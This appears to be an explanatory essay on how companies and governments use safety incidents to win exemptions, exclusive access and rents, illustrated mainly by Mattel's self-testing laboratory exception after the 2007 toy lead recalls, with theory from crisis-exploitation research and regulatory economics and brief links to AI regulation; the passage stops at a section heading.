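# How safety incidents are used to obtain exclusive access and exemptions from rules

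## What counts as exploiting a safety incident?

A safety incident is an accident, security breach, loss of control or near miss that becomes publicly known and that people take as evidence of danger. Incidents often lead to new rules, and many of those rules make people safer. But incidents also give companies and governments a chance to obtain things they could not get before, such as exclusive rights, barriers against competitors, exemptions from rules that bind everyone else, or immunity from lawsuits. This matters for AI now because governments are still writing the rules for it, and the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) both have the incidents and propose the remedies. The first real AI cases date from 2025 and 2026. One is a request for an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to coordinate in ways that would otherwise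 break competition law or risk breaking it.

### The toy recalls of 2007

An older, much smaller case shows the parts more clearly. On 2 August 2007 Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the American toy maker Mattel, recalled about 967,000 toys because of lead in the paint. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for toys and household goods, published the notice as *Fisher-Price Recalls Licensed Character Toys Due To Lead Poisoning Hazard* (2007). A later CPSC notice, *Mattel Recalls Various Barbie Accessory Toys* (2007), added about 675,000 toys on 4 September, and further recalls followed into October. The CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009) gives the total as about 95 models and up to 2 million imported toys. All had more lead in their paint than the 0.06 percent that federal law had allowed since 1978. The $2.3 million penalty was a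 little over a dollar per toy. Both companies denied knowingly breaking the law.

On 12 September 2007, Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, told a Senate subcommittee that outside manufacturers and their subcontractors were to blame for the lead in its toys, some through carelessness and some by deliberately breaking Mattel's rules (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 110-261*). Jerry Storch, who ran the retailer Toys "R" Us, told the senators that toy makers tested the first batch of a product and re-tested from time to time, and that someone had apparently swapped the approved paint for a leaded one between tests. On this account, the tests worked, but companies did not run them often enough.

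The toy industry's largest companies asked the government to require every toy company to hire independent laboratories to check some portion of its toys, according to a New York Times story cited in Krauskopf (2007), *Congress Looks Into Mattel After Toy Recalls; Toymakers Call For Safety Tests*. The U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008), which became law on 14 August 2008, went further. It cut the permitted lead in paint from 0.06 to 0.009 percent and limited the lead in any part of a children's product to 600 parts per million, falling to 300 after a year and to 100 after three years where technically feasible. It also required makers of children's products, large and small, to have samples tested by an accredited "third party" laboratory, one that the maker does not own or control, before putting the product on sale.

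That last duty fell hardest on small firms, because a maker pays to test each design, however few toys it sells. William John Woods, who made wooden toys finished with walnut oil and beeswax, told reporters, in remarks quoted by FindLaw, that $400 of tests for each of his 80 or so items would cost him about $30,000. A board member of the Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of 592 small businesses formed in response to the Act, told senators that testing and labelling costs could have closed a business whose products were safe. CPSC commissioner Anne Northup, a critic of the law, wrote in 2011 that the agency's own staff had put its total cost "in the billions of dollars range", and that small businesses without the market power to demand compliant materials from suppliers had suffered most. All three wanted the law loosened, and Woods's figure is an estimate. But nobody seriously disputed that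 the fees were a heavier burden for small workshops than for multinationals.

As an exception to its rule on independent laboratories, the Act let a manufacturer's own laboratory count as a third party if the CPSC found that using it would protect consumers at least as well as using an outside laboratory. The laboratory also needed procedures to shield its results from pressure by the company, notify the CPSC at once of any attempt to hide or influence a result, and let people report such pressure confidentially. The CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) calls such a laboratory "firewalled". Mattel pushed hard for the provision while Congress was considering the bill, and spent more than $1 million on lobbying across all issues in 2008, according to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2009).

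In July 2009, about six weeks after the regulator announced the penalty, its staff recommended the first seven firewalled laboratories, all of which belonged to Mattel. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009), prepared for the vote, lists two sites in Mexico, two in China and one each in Malaysia, Indonesia and California. Staff backed all seven for lead-paint tests and four for small-parts tests, which check for choking hazards. They turned down two further requests, one for lead in metal jewellery and one for small parts. The commissioners approved the laboratories 3-0 and issued no press release.

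The approval was narrower than the Los Angeles Times headline *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* suggests. Mattel no longer had to pay someone else to test its toys, but it still had to test them in laboratories that held the same international accreditation as independent ones and had to be re-examined at least every two years.

### A working definition

Someone exploits a safety incident when they use it to justify a privilege that benefits them beyond what the safety problem requires. The toy case shows that each part of this definition (the incident, the privilege and the extra benefit) needs some care.

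The incident has to be public, but it can be small. Eckert told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the lead recalls covered less than half of one percent of the toys Mattel had made in the previous twelve months. Congress acted because of the attention the recalls received. The CPSC's acting chairman, Thomas Moore, credited "highly publicized toy recalls" with helping to spur the new law.

A privilege here is any legal right or practical advantage that others lack, and its link to the incident can be indirect. The recalls of Mattel toys with lead on them justified a new duty for everyone, and the same statute contained the exception that covered Mattel's laboratories. No one cited the lead as a reason to trust those laboratories, but without the recalls there would have been no duty to be exempt from. So a privilege counts if the incident justifies either the privilege itself or the rule that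 makes it valuable.

The surplus benefit is the hard part to establish because it requires a comparison with a hypothetical, the narrowest measure that would have dealt with the danger. Mattel had a real argument that its exception fell within that measure. Its spokeswoman told reporters that its testers worked "feet away from our production lines", which let it do more testing than any other toy company. If Storch was right that infrequent testing caused the trouble, laboratories beside the factory are a sensible remedy. Claims Journal noted that neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had recalled a toy for lead since 2007.

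Jill Chuckas, who owned a small business called Crafty Baby, was not persuaded. "Their labs were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with," she told the Associated Press, in a story The Honolulu Advertiser carried in 2010. Mattel's case has a second weakness, which seems more serious. Nothing in the Act stopped a company from testing in its own laboratories as often as it liked and also sending samples outside, as Mattel did with some products. The exception removed only the outside check, and the need for frequent testing doesn't justify removing it.

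It is also unclear whether the regulator had much evidence when it judged the two kinds of laboratory equally protective. According to Ewell, a committee of four senior staff reviewed training records, quality manuals, organisational charts and accreditation certificates. Those documents help show whether a laboratory can resist pressure from its owner, but they are little help in judging whether it catches more lead than an independent one would. The exception probably did give Mattel something beyond what safety required, though how much is uncertain.

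The exception may not have saved Mattel much. At Woods's figure of $400 per design, testing adds $4 to the cost of each toy in a run of 100, and less than half a cent in a run of 100,000. Most of the gap between Mattel and a small workshop therefore came from scale, and would have existed even if Mattel had paid outside laboratories like everyone else. The exception is worth more to a company that tests many batches and wants results quickly, but there is no public figure for what Mattel saved.

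The exception Mattel lobbied for was open to any company, but by 2010 it had mostly benefited Mattel. That year the CPSC voted 5-0 to recognise four more firewalled laboratories, two of which belonged to other companies. After the vote, nine of the 11 firewalled laboratories were Mattel's, according to In Compliance Magazine, which also counted nearly 250 independent laboratories. In 2017, only one of three applicants was a Mattel laboratory, according to the CPSC's *Accreditation of Three Conformity Assessment Bodies as "Firewalled" Third Party Laboratories* (2017).

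Small makers also got relief in 2011, when Congress let firms with no more than $1 million in annual sales use cheaper forms of testing for products of which they made no more than 7,500 units a year. But the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* excludes several hazards from that relief, including lead paint and small parts. A small maker of painted toys must still pay an outside laboratory for tests that Mattel may do in its own laboratories. The exclusion has an obvious safety reason, since lead and choking are grave dangers to a child, but one might give the same reason for wanting an outside check on Mattel.

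A law passed after an incident can make products safer and also create a private advantage, so none of this makes the Act a bad law. In the CPSC's *TIA International Toy Fair* (2010), the head of the regulator told the industry that Congress had set the lowest lead limits in the world and that many manufacturers had improved their designs and testing. Ten years after the Act passed, a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2018) quoted the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics praising both the lead limits and the mandatory toy standard. These are the judgements of a regulator and of campaigners for the law, not measurements of lead in children's blood, but stricter limits on a known poison are a plausible gain.

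### Carve-outs, rents and capture

Three terms from law and economics describe what happened more precisely. A carve-out exempts a party from a rule that still applies to others or that previously applied to that party. The firewall clause is a carve-out with conditions.

In economics, a rent is income above what a competitive market would pay. Here it means such income when it comes from a legal privilege. If a rule forces small toy makers to raise prices or close, and a large maker can charge more as a result, the extra income is a rent. A saving on test fees is also a rent if competitors must keep paying those fees and so cannot push the price down.

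Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts steer its regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, an advocacy group in California, came close to alleging capture when he said it was "really ironic" that a principal source of the problem was getting favourable treatment. The lobbying and the quiet vote fit that charge, but other facts fit it poorly. The staff applied criteria that they had published in advance and refused two of Mattel's requests, and their agency had just fined the company. A decision that favours industry is not enough to establish capture, because capture is a claim about why the regulator acted.

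### Who asks, and what they can gain

Mattel was the firm at fault, perhaps the most surprising kind of beneficiary. A rival with a clean record can also gain, by asking for a rule it already meets. So can a government. At the 2007 hearing, Senator Sam Brownback proposed answering the recalls with tariffs on Chinese goods until China let its currency float, and he linked the issue to lost American jobs and foreign bans on American beef. He also wanted Chinese factories inspected, which would have addressed lead, but the exchange rate was unrelated to lead. The Act included no such tariff.

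A government agency's request is not suspect just because it follows an incident. The CPSC's acting chairman, Nancy Nord, told Congress that the agency lacked the resources to monitor imports, and a paediatrician testified that its staff had shrunk from 978 in 1980 to about 400. More money for inspection directly addresses that problem.

The privileges themselves fall into a handful of types:

- *Exclusive access* is a right or practical ability to use a resource, market or AI model that others are denied.
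- A *barrier to entry* is a cost or condition that keeps new competitors out. Testing fees can work as one even if nobody intends it.
- An *exemption from rules*, or carve-out, may free one firm or a whole industry. Toys "R" Us asked for federal action in place of a "patchwork quilt" of state laws, which can simplify compliance but can also free companies from states with tougher standards.
- A *liability shield* is a carve-out that limits or removes a company's duty to pay for harm it causes. The toy makers got none.
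- *Permission to coordinate* lets competitors act together where competition law would otherwise stand in the way. Much cooperation on safety needs no special permission: by September 2007 the Toy Industry Association, the American trade body, was already developing common test procedures for its members.

### Staging and sincerity

Opportunism of this kind differs from staging an incident, which means causing or faking it for the sake of what will follow, though people often confuse the two. Staging is a far more serious charge and needs its own evidence. Proof that a company gained from an incident is not evidence that the company wanted it. Mattel paid for recalls and a penalty, apologised in public, and had every reason to wish that the lead had never reached its toys, but it could still make good use of the law that resulted.

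Exploiting an incident can also be confused with sincerely seeking a rule that happens to be profitable. The toy industry's request for mandatory testing is an example. Time's *It's September* attributed the request to fear of losing parents' confidence before Christmas. The rule would also have cost established firms little. Kidscreen's *Price Hike on the Horizon?* (2007) reported that Daniel Grossman, the trade association's chairman, believed most manufacturers had already improved their testing enough to comply with the association's own new programme. And more testing was a reasonable response to lead paint. A toy executive could honestly have supported the rule for all three reasons.

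That request does not count as exploitation just because it benefited the companies. It also matters whether the rule went further than the danger did, and for whose benefit. A duty to test beeswax-coated maple for toxins arguably went too far. But in Krauskopf's account, the companies had proposed checks on only a portion of each firm's toys, and Congress wrote the broader duty. Nobody may have intended the burden on Woods and others like him. The firewall clause is different because Mattel asked for that specific advantage. Even so, the definition does not require bad faith, and Mattel may well have believed that its own laboratories were the best in the business. Evidence of motive, such as whether a company wanted the same privilege before the incident, is a separate matter.

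## How does an incident turn into a change of rules?

The toy safety Act became law quickly, a year and twelve days after the first Fisher-Price recall. Many incidents that did far more harm have led to no new law, so harm alone cannot explain why some incidents change the rules and others don't. Political scientists who study crises look mostly at how people describe an event afterwards, whom they blame, and which proposals they already have ready.

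### Crisis exploitation

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) gives the most direct account. It defines crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of crisis rhetoric to change how much support office-holders and public policies have. The term is neutral, so it covers a minister who cites a mine explosion to get ventilation rules passed, even if the rules are exactly what miners need. Exploitation in the toy case is narrower because it involves a privilege beyond what safety requires.

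On this theory, people respond to a disruptive event in one of three ways. Some deny that it is a crisis and regard it as an unfortunate incident that should have few consequences. Others consider it grave and see a threat to the status quo, so they defend the people in charge and the existing policies. A third group also considers it grave but sees an opportunity to attack the status quo, because they think the event exposed what was wrong with it. The struggle between these groups is called a framing contest.

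People first dispute whether the incident amounts to a crisis. If those who deny it prevail, the matter ends there; otherwise the argument moves to cause and blame. Blame falls on people who can lose their jobs when the cause is internal, such as an ignored warning or a badly run agency, and is more diffuse when the cause is external, such as the weather or a foreign enemy. The Senate hearing on toys included both kinds of explanation. Mattel's chief executive played down the scale of the recalls and blamed outside manufacturers, while the regulator's acting chairman pointed to her agency's lack of resources.

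Boin and colleagues separate two games that follow from the contest. In the political game, critics decide whether to blame office-holders, who decide whether to accept or deny responsibility. Office-holders usually escape if critics hold back, but if critics attack and office-holders deny everything, the result is a showdown that either side may win. In the policy game, advocates of change choose between demanding an overhaul and asking for modest reform, while defenders choose between resisting outright and conceding something small to contain the pressure.

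The two games can end quite differently. An earlier statement of the theory, by Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, rates the outcomes of 14 crises, including these five:

| Crisis | Effect on leaders | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid train bombings, 2004 | Prime minister's party lost the election | Withdrawal of Spanish troops from Iraq |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Surge in popularity for the president and the mayor | Major security reform |
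| Indian Ocean tsunami (Norway), 2004 | Escaped after admitting errors | Government proposed a major overhaul of crisis response |
| Dioxin contamination in Belgium, 1999 | Ministers resigned, governing parties lost the election | Minor adjustments |
| Collapse of a hall in Israel, 2001 | None | None, though a commission urged major restructuring |

By their ratings, leaders suffered damage in seven of the 14 crises, escaped it in five and came out stronger in two. Half of the crises led to real policy reform, and the rest led to fine-tuning or no change.

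Boin and colleagues suggest, based on the 15 cases behind the 2009 article, that office-holders are more likely to stay in office if they enter the crisis with political capital, if most people see the cause as external, and if an expert commission rather than a parliament leads the inquiry. A policy's fate depends more on whether advocates of change can build a coalition strong enough to overcome its defenders.

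These are hypotheses. In 2008 the three wrote that the cases could not support general claims, because nobody had selected them for systematic comparison and each case author had used a different framework. They drew the theory from the cases, so those cases cannot also test it. In 2009 they still called their factors only "potentially crucial". In *From crisis to reform?* (2022), Boin and 't Hart conceded that it is hard to predict whose frame will win, since that depends on the frame's quality, its fit with the crisis, its promoters' skill and the audience. The theory is therefore more useful for describing a contest afterwards than for predicting its outcome.

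### Solutions that wait for a problem

Framing contests help explain who prevails, but not where the new rules come from. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes three mostly independent streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections and shifts in the public mood. A disaster can draw attention to a problem and open a "policy window". Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have invested time in a proposal. Before the window closes, they present their proposal as a solution to the problem, though it often predates the problem.

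By the 1930s, the US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was widely regarded as obsolete, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). By 1937 its critics and defenders had settled most of their disagreements about a replacement, but Congress had stalled. Then more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an unsafe medicine, and Congress passed the new law in 1938. Likewise, in the Madrid case, the Spanish opposition had already promised to leave Iraq when the bombs went off.

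So the fact that a proposal predates an incident is weak evidence of bad faith. The drug bill had been pending for years, and it addressed the danger that killed those patients. But Kingdon's mechanism doesn't guarantee that a proposal will address the danger behind the incident. Senator Brownback's proposed tariffs on Chinese goods were also a solution in search of a problem.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events themselves. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. His explanation of how these events affect policy depends on the last condition. Groups that dominate an issue normally hear of trouble first and can manage it quietly. When everyone learns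 of it at once, they lose this advantage, and groups that usually lose can use the event to recruit allies. The dominant groups respond by trying to play down the event.

Birkland, as quoted by Boin and 't Hart, also says that a government has learned when changes in policy address the "proximate causes" of the failure. By that standard, requiring more frequent toy testing counts as learning if infrequent testing had let the lead through. The exception for Mattel's own laboratories is harder to defend that way.

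### Threats beyond ordinary politics

A proposal that benefits from a policy window still has to go through ordinary bargaining. Securitisation, a concept that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), lets the proposal's advocate skip much of that bargaining. Someone with authority makes a securitising move by declaring that something people value, such as the state or its population, faces a threat to its existence, and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. If the relevant audience accepts the declaration, measures that people would otherwise reject become acceptable, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on who may hold a technology.

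Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde studied how people come to treat something as a security matter, whether or not the danger is real. After the toy recalls, senators held a hearing and Congress passed a statute in the usual way, without treating the toys as a security matter. But the concept explains why people might accept exclusive access, including to AI models that a developer calls too dangerous for general release, when they would refuse such an unequal arrangement in calmer times. Exceptional measures can also outlast the threat, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

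One weakness is that the theory is vague about who the audience is. This matters when a few officials can grant a privilege without a public vote, because they may be the only people who need persuading.

### Friedman's advice and Klein's accusation

In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to keep alternative policies available until a crisis came. This strategy is not limited to one party. Boin and 't Hart cite Rahm Emanuel, chief of staff to President Obama, who told journalists during the financial crisis that one should never let a serious crisis go to waste.

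The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein made Friedman's remark central to her argument in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She accused advocates of free markets of using coups, wars and natural disasters to impose privatisation and deregulation while the public was too disoriented to resist. Her examples run from Chile after the 1973 coup to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. New Orleans supports her argument well. Three months after the storm, Friedman called the ruin of the city's schools both a tragedy and an opportunity for radical reform. Officials went on to replace most of the city's traditional public schools with charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run.

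The main criticism of Klein's evidence is that she chose episodes that fit her argument. *The Klein Doctrine* (Norberg, 2008) makes this criticism and adds that countries with freer markets tend to be more democratic, whereas Klein links free markets with repression. Norberg wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours many of the policies Klein attacks, but the point about selection doesn't depend on his politics. Crises have also enlarged the state. The Depression led to the New Deal in the United States, and the crash of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III banking rules, which *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists as responses to the crash. Klein's cases show that people sometimes use a disaster to get what they already wanted, but not how often this happens or whether free-marketeers do it more than others.

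### How often do disasters change the law?

Incidents lead to changes of rules less often than most people assume. Boin and 't Hart write that research has not confirmed the belief that crises bring reform, and that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of policy.

In the most detailed study of votes, *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn looked at how the US House of Representatives voted after five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He took 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002 from the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, and identified 15 that followed closely from one of the disasters. He then compared how the same members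 voted on those 15 and on other environmental bills in the same year.

Kahn's *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) reports that members were, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills than on ordinary ones. Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists in Congress overreached. The typical sponsor of an ordinary bill took the pro-environment side in 57 percent of votes, and the typical sponsor of a disaster bill in 73 percent. When Kahn accounted for the sponsor's record, in the years for which he had it, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress," he wrote. After Three Mile Island, for instance, the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135, but agreed to make the nuclear regulator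 report which reactors met specific safety rules.

Results for individual disasters differed widely from the average. Members were 15 points more likely to vote green on bills about Love Canal and 27 points less likely on bills about Chernobyl. Among the roughly half of members for whom Kahn had campaign finance data, those who took no corporate money became somewhat more likely to support the disaster bills. Each increase of ten percentage points in the corporate share of a member's campaign funds lowered the likelihood by 7.5 points.

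Federal law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. The House voted in 1975 on removing the cap and in 1987, after both nuclear accidents, on raising it. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The proposals differed, which may explain some of the switching, but the accidents did not turn these members against the cap.

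Kahn's result is limited because the scorecard mostly leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agreed. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend more on training nuclear inspectors, but that vote isn't among his key votes. A disaster that created a consensus would barely affect the scores. Congress created Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, after Love Canal, and by 2000 the government had spent about $30 billion on it. Congress also passed an oil-spill liability law after the Exxon Valdez spill, after being deadlocked over one since 1975. So the study is good evidence that disasters don't make legislators vote greener on contested bills, but much weaker evidence about whether disasters lead to new laws.

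Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Most countries reported better policies for reducing disaster risk, but those with more frequent or deadlier disasters than usual did not report more improvement than the others. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami, while Chile, which also had unusually large losses, reported one of the biggest improvements. The size of a disaster therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much policy improves afterwards, although governments scored their own progress, and some may have started with good policies and had little left to fix.

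*Policy Shock*, a comparative volume edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), contains ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses range from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. The closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), explains that the editors studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow. The book therefore shows how rules change after a crisis but can't be used to estimate how often they do. As possible examples of crises without significant regulatory change, the editors name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Boin and colleagues, however, credit Katrina with an overhaul of policy in several fields, including emergency planning, so a count of successful reforms depends heavily on what qualifies as reform.

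### Why many incidents change nothing

Timing is one reason. Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write. Attention fades much sooner. Kahn found that New York Times coverage of the disasters he tracked fell to nothing within three years. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings dropped from 52 in the Congress sitting at the time of the accident to three in the 1987–88 Congress.

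Distance from an incident also helps the defenders of existing rules. Balleisen's idea of distance includes geography and how similar the technologies and institutions seem. Kahn writes that Chernobyl had little effect on American nuclear regulation. The US regulator argued that American reactors had different designs and stronger containment, which was a reasonable technical argument but also the interpretation that called for the least change.

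The industry concerned also resists new rules. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, law professor Kysar said in Live Science's *Disaster Laws* that oil companies could threaten to move to countries with looser rules, and that members of Congress would work hard to prevent job losses. His colleague Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell said that agencies might not enforce new rules effectively, and that legislators were reviving proposals from after the Exxon Valdez spill that Congress had watered down the first time.

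Sometimes no reform is ready, or recovery takes the money and effort that prevention would need. Balleisen puts a government's earlier investment in blocked reforms first on his list of what separates significant change from cosmetic change. Repeated events and identifiable villains and victims also help. The toy recalls had most of these advantages. They came in waves for months, the victims were children, and the danger was in people's homes.

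### From office-holders to companies

Nearly all of this research is about politicians and agencies. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) gives examples of how governments respond to crises, including tighter standards, heavier penalties, new institutions and delegation to private actors, but not exclusive rights, exemptions or immunity. In *Crisis exploitation*, the gain is support for office-holders and policies, but a company doesn't need votes or a ministry. Applying the theory to companies therefore goes beyond this research and needs to be justified.

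Part of this account also applies to companies. A company has reasons to argue about how serious an incident was and who caused it, and it can bring a prepared proposal to a policy window as well as a senator can. It cannot change the law itself, so it has to persuade someone who can. It plays the same role in the policy game as any other advocate or defender, though it usually has more money.

The three postures fit less well because they assume that people who call an event grave will either defend the status quo or attack it. A company can do both at once by treating the danger as serious enough to justify new rules while denying that its own conduct was the problem. In 2007 Mattel blamed its suppliers while the largest toy makers were asking for mandatory testing. Birkland's mechanism also fits less well because it depends on surprise, which is lost when a company learns of an incident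 in its own factory or computer systems well before anyone else and can influence when and how the public hears of it.

The biggest gap is that framing contests take place in public, but an exemption may be easiest to win when few people are paying attention. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win on issues that voters ignore and does worse on those they follow. An incident draws attention to the danger, which ought to weaken the industry, but the technical clauses of the resulting law can still go unnoticed.

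Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes two alternative explanations of regulation. In one, a tragedy arouses the public and forces politicians to act. In the other, capture theory, industry shapes the rules. The toy Act suggests that both can be true of the same statute. Public alarm about lead explains the duty to test, but not the exception for a company's own laboratories, which Mattel lobbied for.

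## Why can a company profit from strict rules or special treatment?

Mattel had an obvious reason to want an exception, because it would save money. It is less obvious why the largest toy makers asked for mandatory tests that they would also have to pay for, or why OpenAI asked for tighter rules on AI in 2026. Economists have studied requests like these for more than half a century. Their basic explanation is that a costly rule can benefit a company if it costs competitors more or keeps new ones out of the market.

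### The demand for regulation

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply. As a rule, he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This differed from the traditional view that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. Stigler accepted that governments also force rules on unwilling industries, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but considered these exceptional.

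According to Stigler, an industry may want four things from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, action on related products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help keeping prices up. Cash attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had obtained quotas on imported oil rather than a subsidy. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

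Voters tolerate rules that favour particular industries because each voter loses only a little. Drivers have too little at stake to study oil quotas, but refiners gain enough from the quotas to spend money defending them. A politician who refuses favours to several large industries will face a well-funded campaign from each of them to elect someone who will grant them.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway.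 Concern for the road surface can't explain that difference. In his second test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws early, more than half of the statistical relationships were insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

Stigler never used the term "regulatory capture" in the article now closely identified with it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after the article puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's data also include a case where politics favoured small firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

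The economist Sam Peltzman later defended a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials the US Food and Drug Administration requires much more easily than small ones, and the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crash, drove many smaller banks out of business. This version is more useful for thinking about safety incidents because it can hold even when the rules do improve safety.

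### What a privilege costs to win

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure how much harm monopolies did. They counted only the sales lost when a monopolist raised its price, and treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers, which might be unfair but wasted nothing. Two studies of the United States put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national output, which seemed far too small to many economists.

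Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that economists' estimates of the harm from monopoly had left out what companies spend to obtain and keep one. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spends $99 on getting rid of its competitors. The firm gains from the spending, but only by $1. Similarly, thieves invest in stealing and their victims invest in protection, and neither investment produces anything.

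Anne Krueger independently reached much the same conclusion and named the activity rent-seeking. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), she examined countries where companies needed a government licence to import goods. Some governments gave out licences in proportion to a firm's factory capacity, so firms had a reason to build capacity they didn't need. Others let officials decide, so firms spent money on trips to the capital, on hiring officials' relatives, or on bribes.

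Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the privileges, not what firms wasted in pursuing them. Krueger thought that waste was difficult or impossible to observe directly, but argued that rents this large would surely attract competition. She also observed that most people who seek rents do not see themselves as rent-seekers, because it is only one part of running an ordinary business. A company's executives could therefore seek a rent after an incident without seeing it that way.

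### Raising rivals' costs

Tullock's monopolist has to pay to remove its competitors. One traditional way is predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up, but this is expensive and may fail. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that making rivals less efficient is often easier. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the company can immediately raise its price or market share, even if they stay in the market. It doesn't have to give up profit first. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that benefits.

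Their model has one large firm that sets the price and many small ones that follow it. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, by *F*, and raises the large firm's average cost by *L*. The large firm is sure to profit if

*F* / *L* > 1 + *e* / (*s* × (1 − *m*))

Here *m* is the large firm's share of the market, *e* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent, and *s* is the percentage by which the small firms expand output in response to the same price rise. The condition requires the price to rise by more than the large firm's costs. If the large firm has half the market, *e* is 1 and *s* is 2, the rule must raise the small firms' costs by more than twice as much as the large firm's.

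If the large firm has 90 percent of the market, the required ratio is six, because its competitors are too small to affect the price much. So a dominant company may gain little by burdening its existing rivals, and has more to gain by keeping out a new one that might grow.

The following illustration, with invented figures, shows how that can work. A safety rule costs every company in an industry $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for an incumbent with revenue of $10 billion, but 50 percent for an entrant with revenue of $100 million. If keeping the entrant out is worth $300 million a year to the incumbent, and the rule does so with probability *p*, the incumbent's expected gain is

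$300 million × *p* − $50 million

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than one in six. Only deterrence caused by the rule counts, so if the entrant would have stayed out anyway, the incumbent has lost $50 million.

Suppose the incumbent in the example obtains an exemption that cuts its own cost to $10 million. It then gains if the chance that the rule deters the entrant is more than one in thirty, so special treatment is worth most when a strict rule still applies to everyone else. Suppose instead that the rule costs each company 0.5 percent of its revenue. The entrant pays $500,000 and probably enters anyway, while the incumbent still pays $50 million. The incumbent's advantage therefore comes from the fixed cost, and a rule can be strict without imposing a fixed cost. The test fees in the toy case were a fixed cost because makers paid them per design.

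In this calculation, the incumbent gains the same amount whether or not the rule makes anyone safer. Customers can benefit too, even at a higher price, if the rule improves the product enough, according to Salop and Scheffman. Parents who no longer trusted painted toys might well have paid more for tested ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

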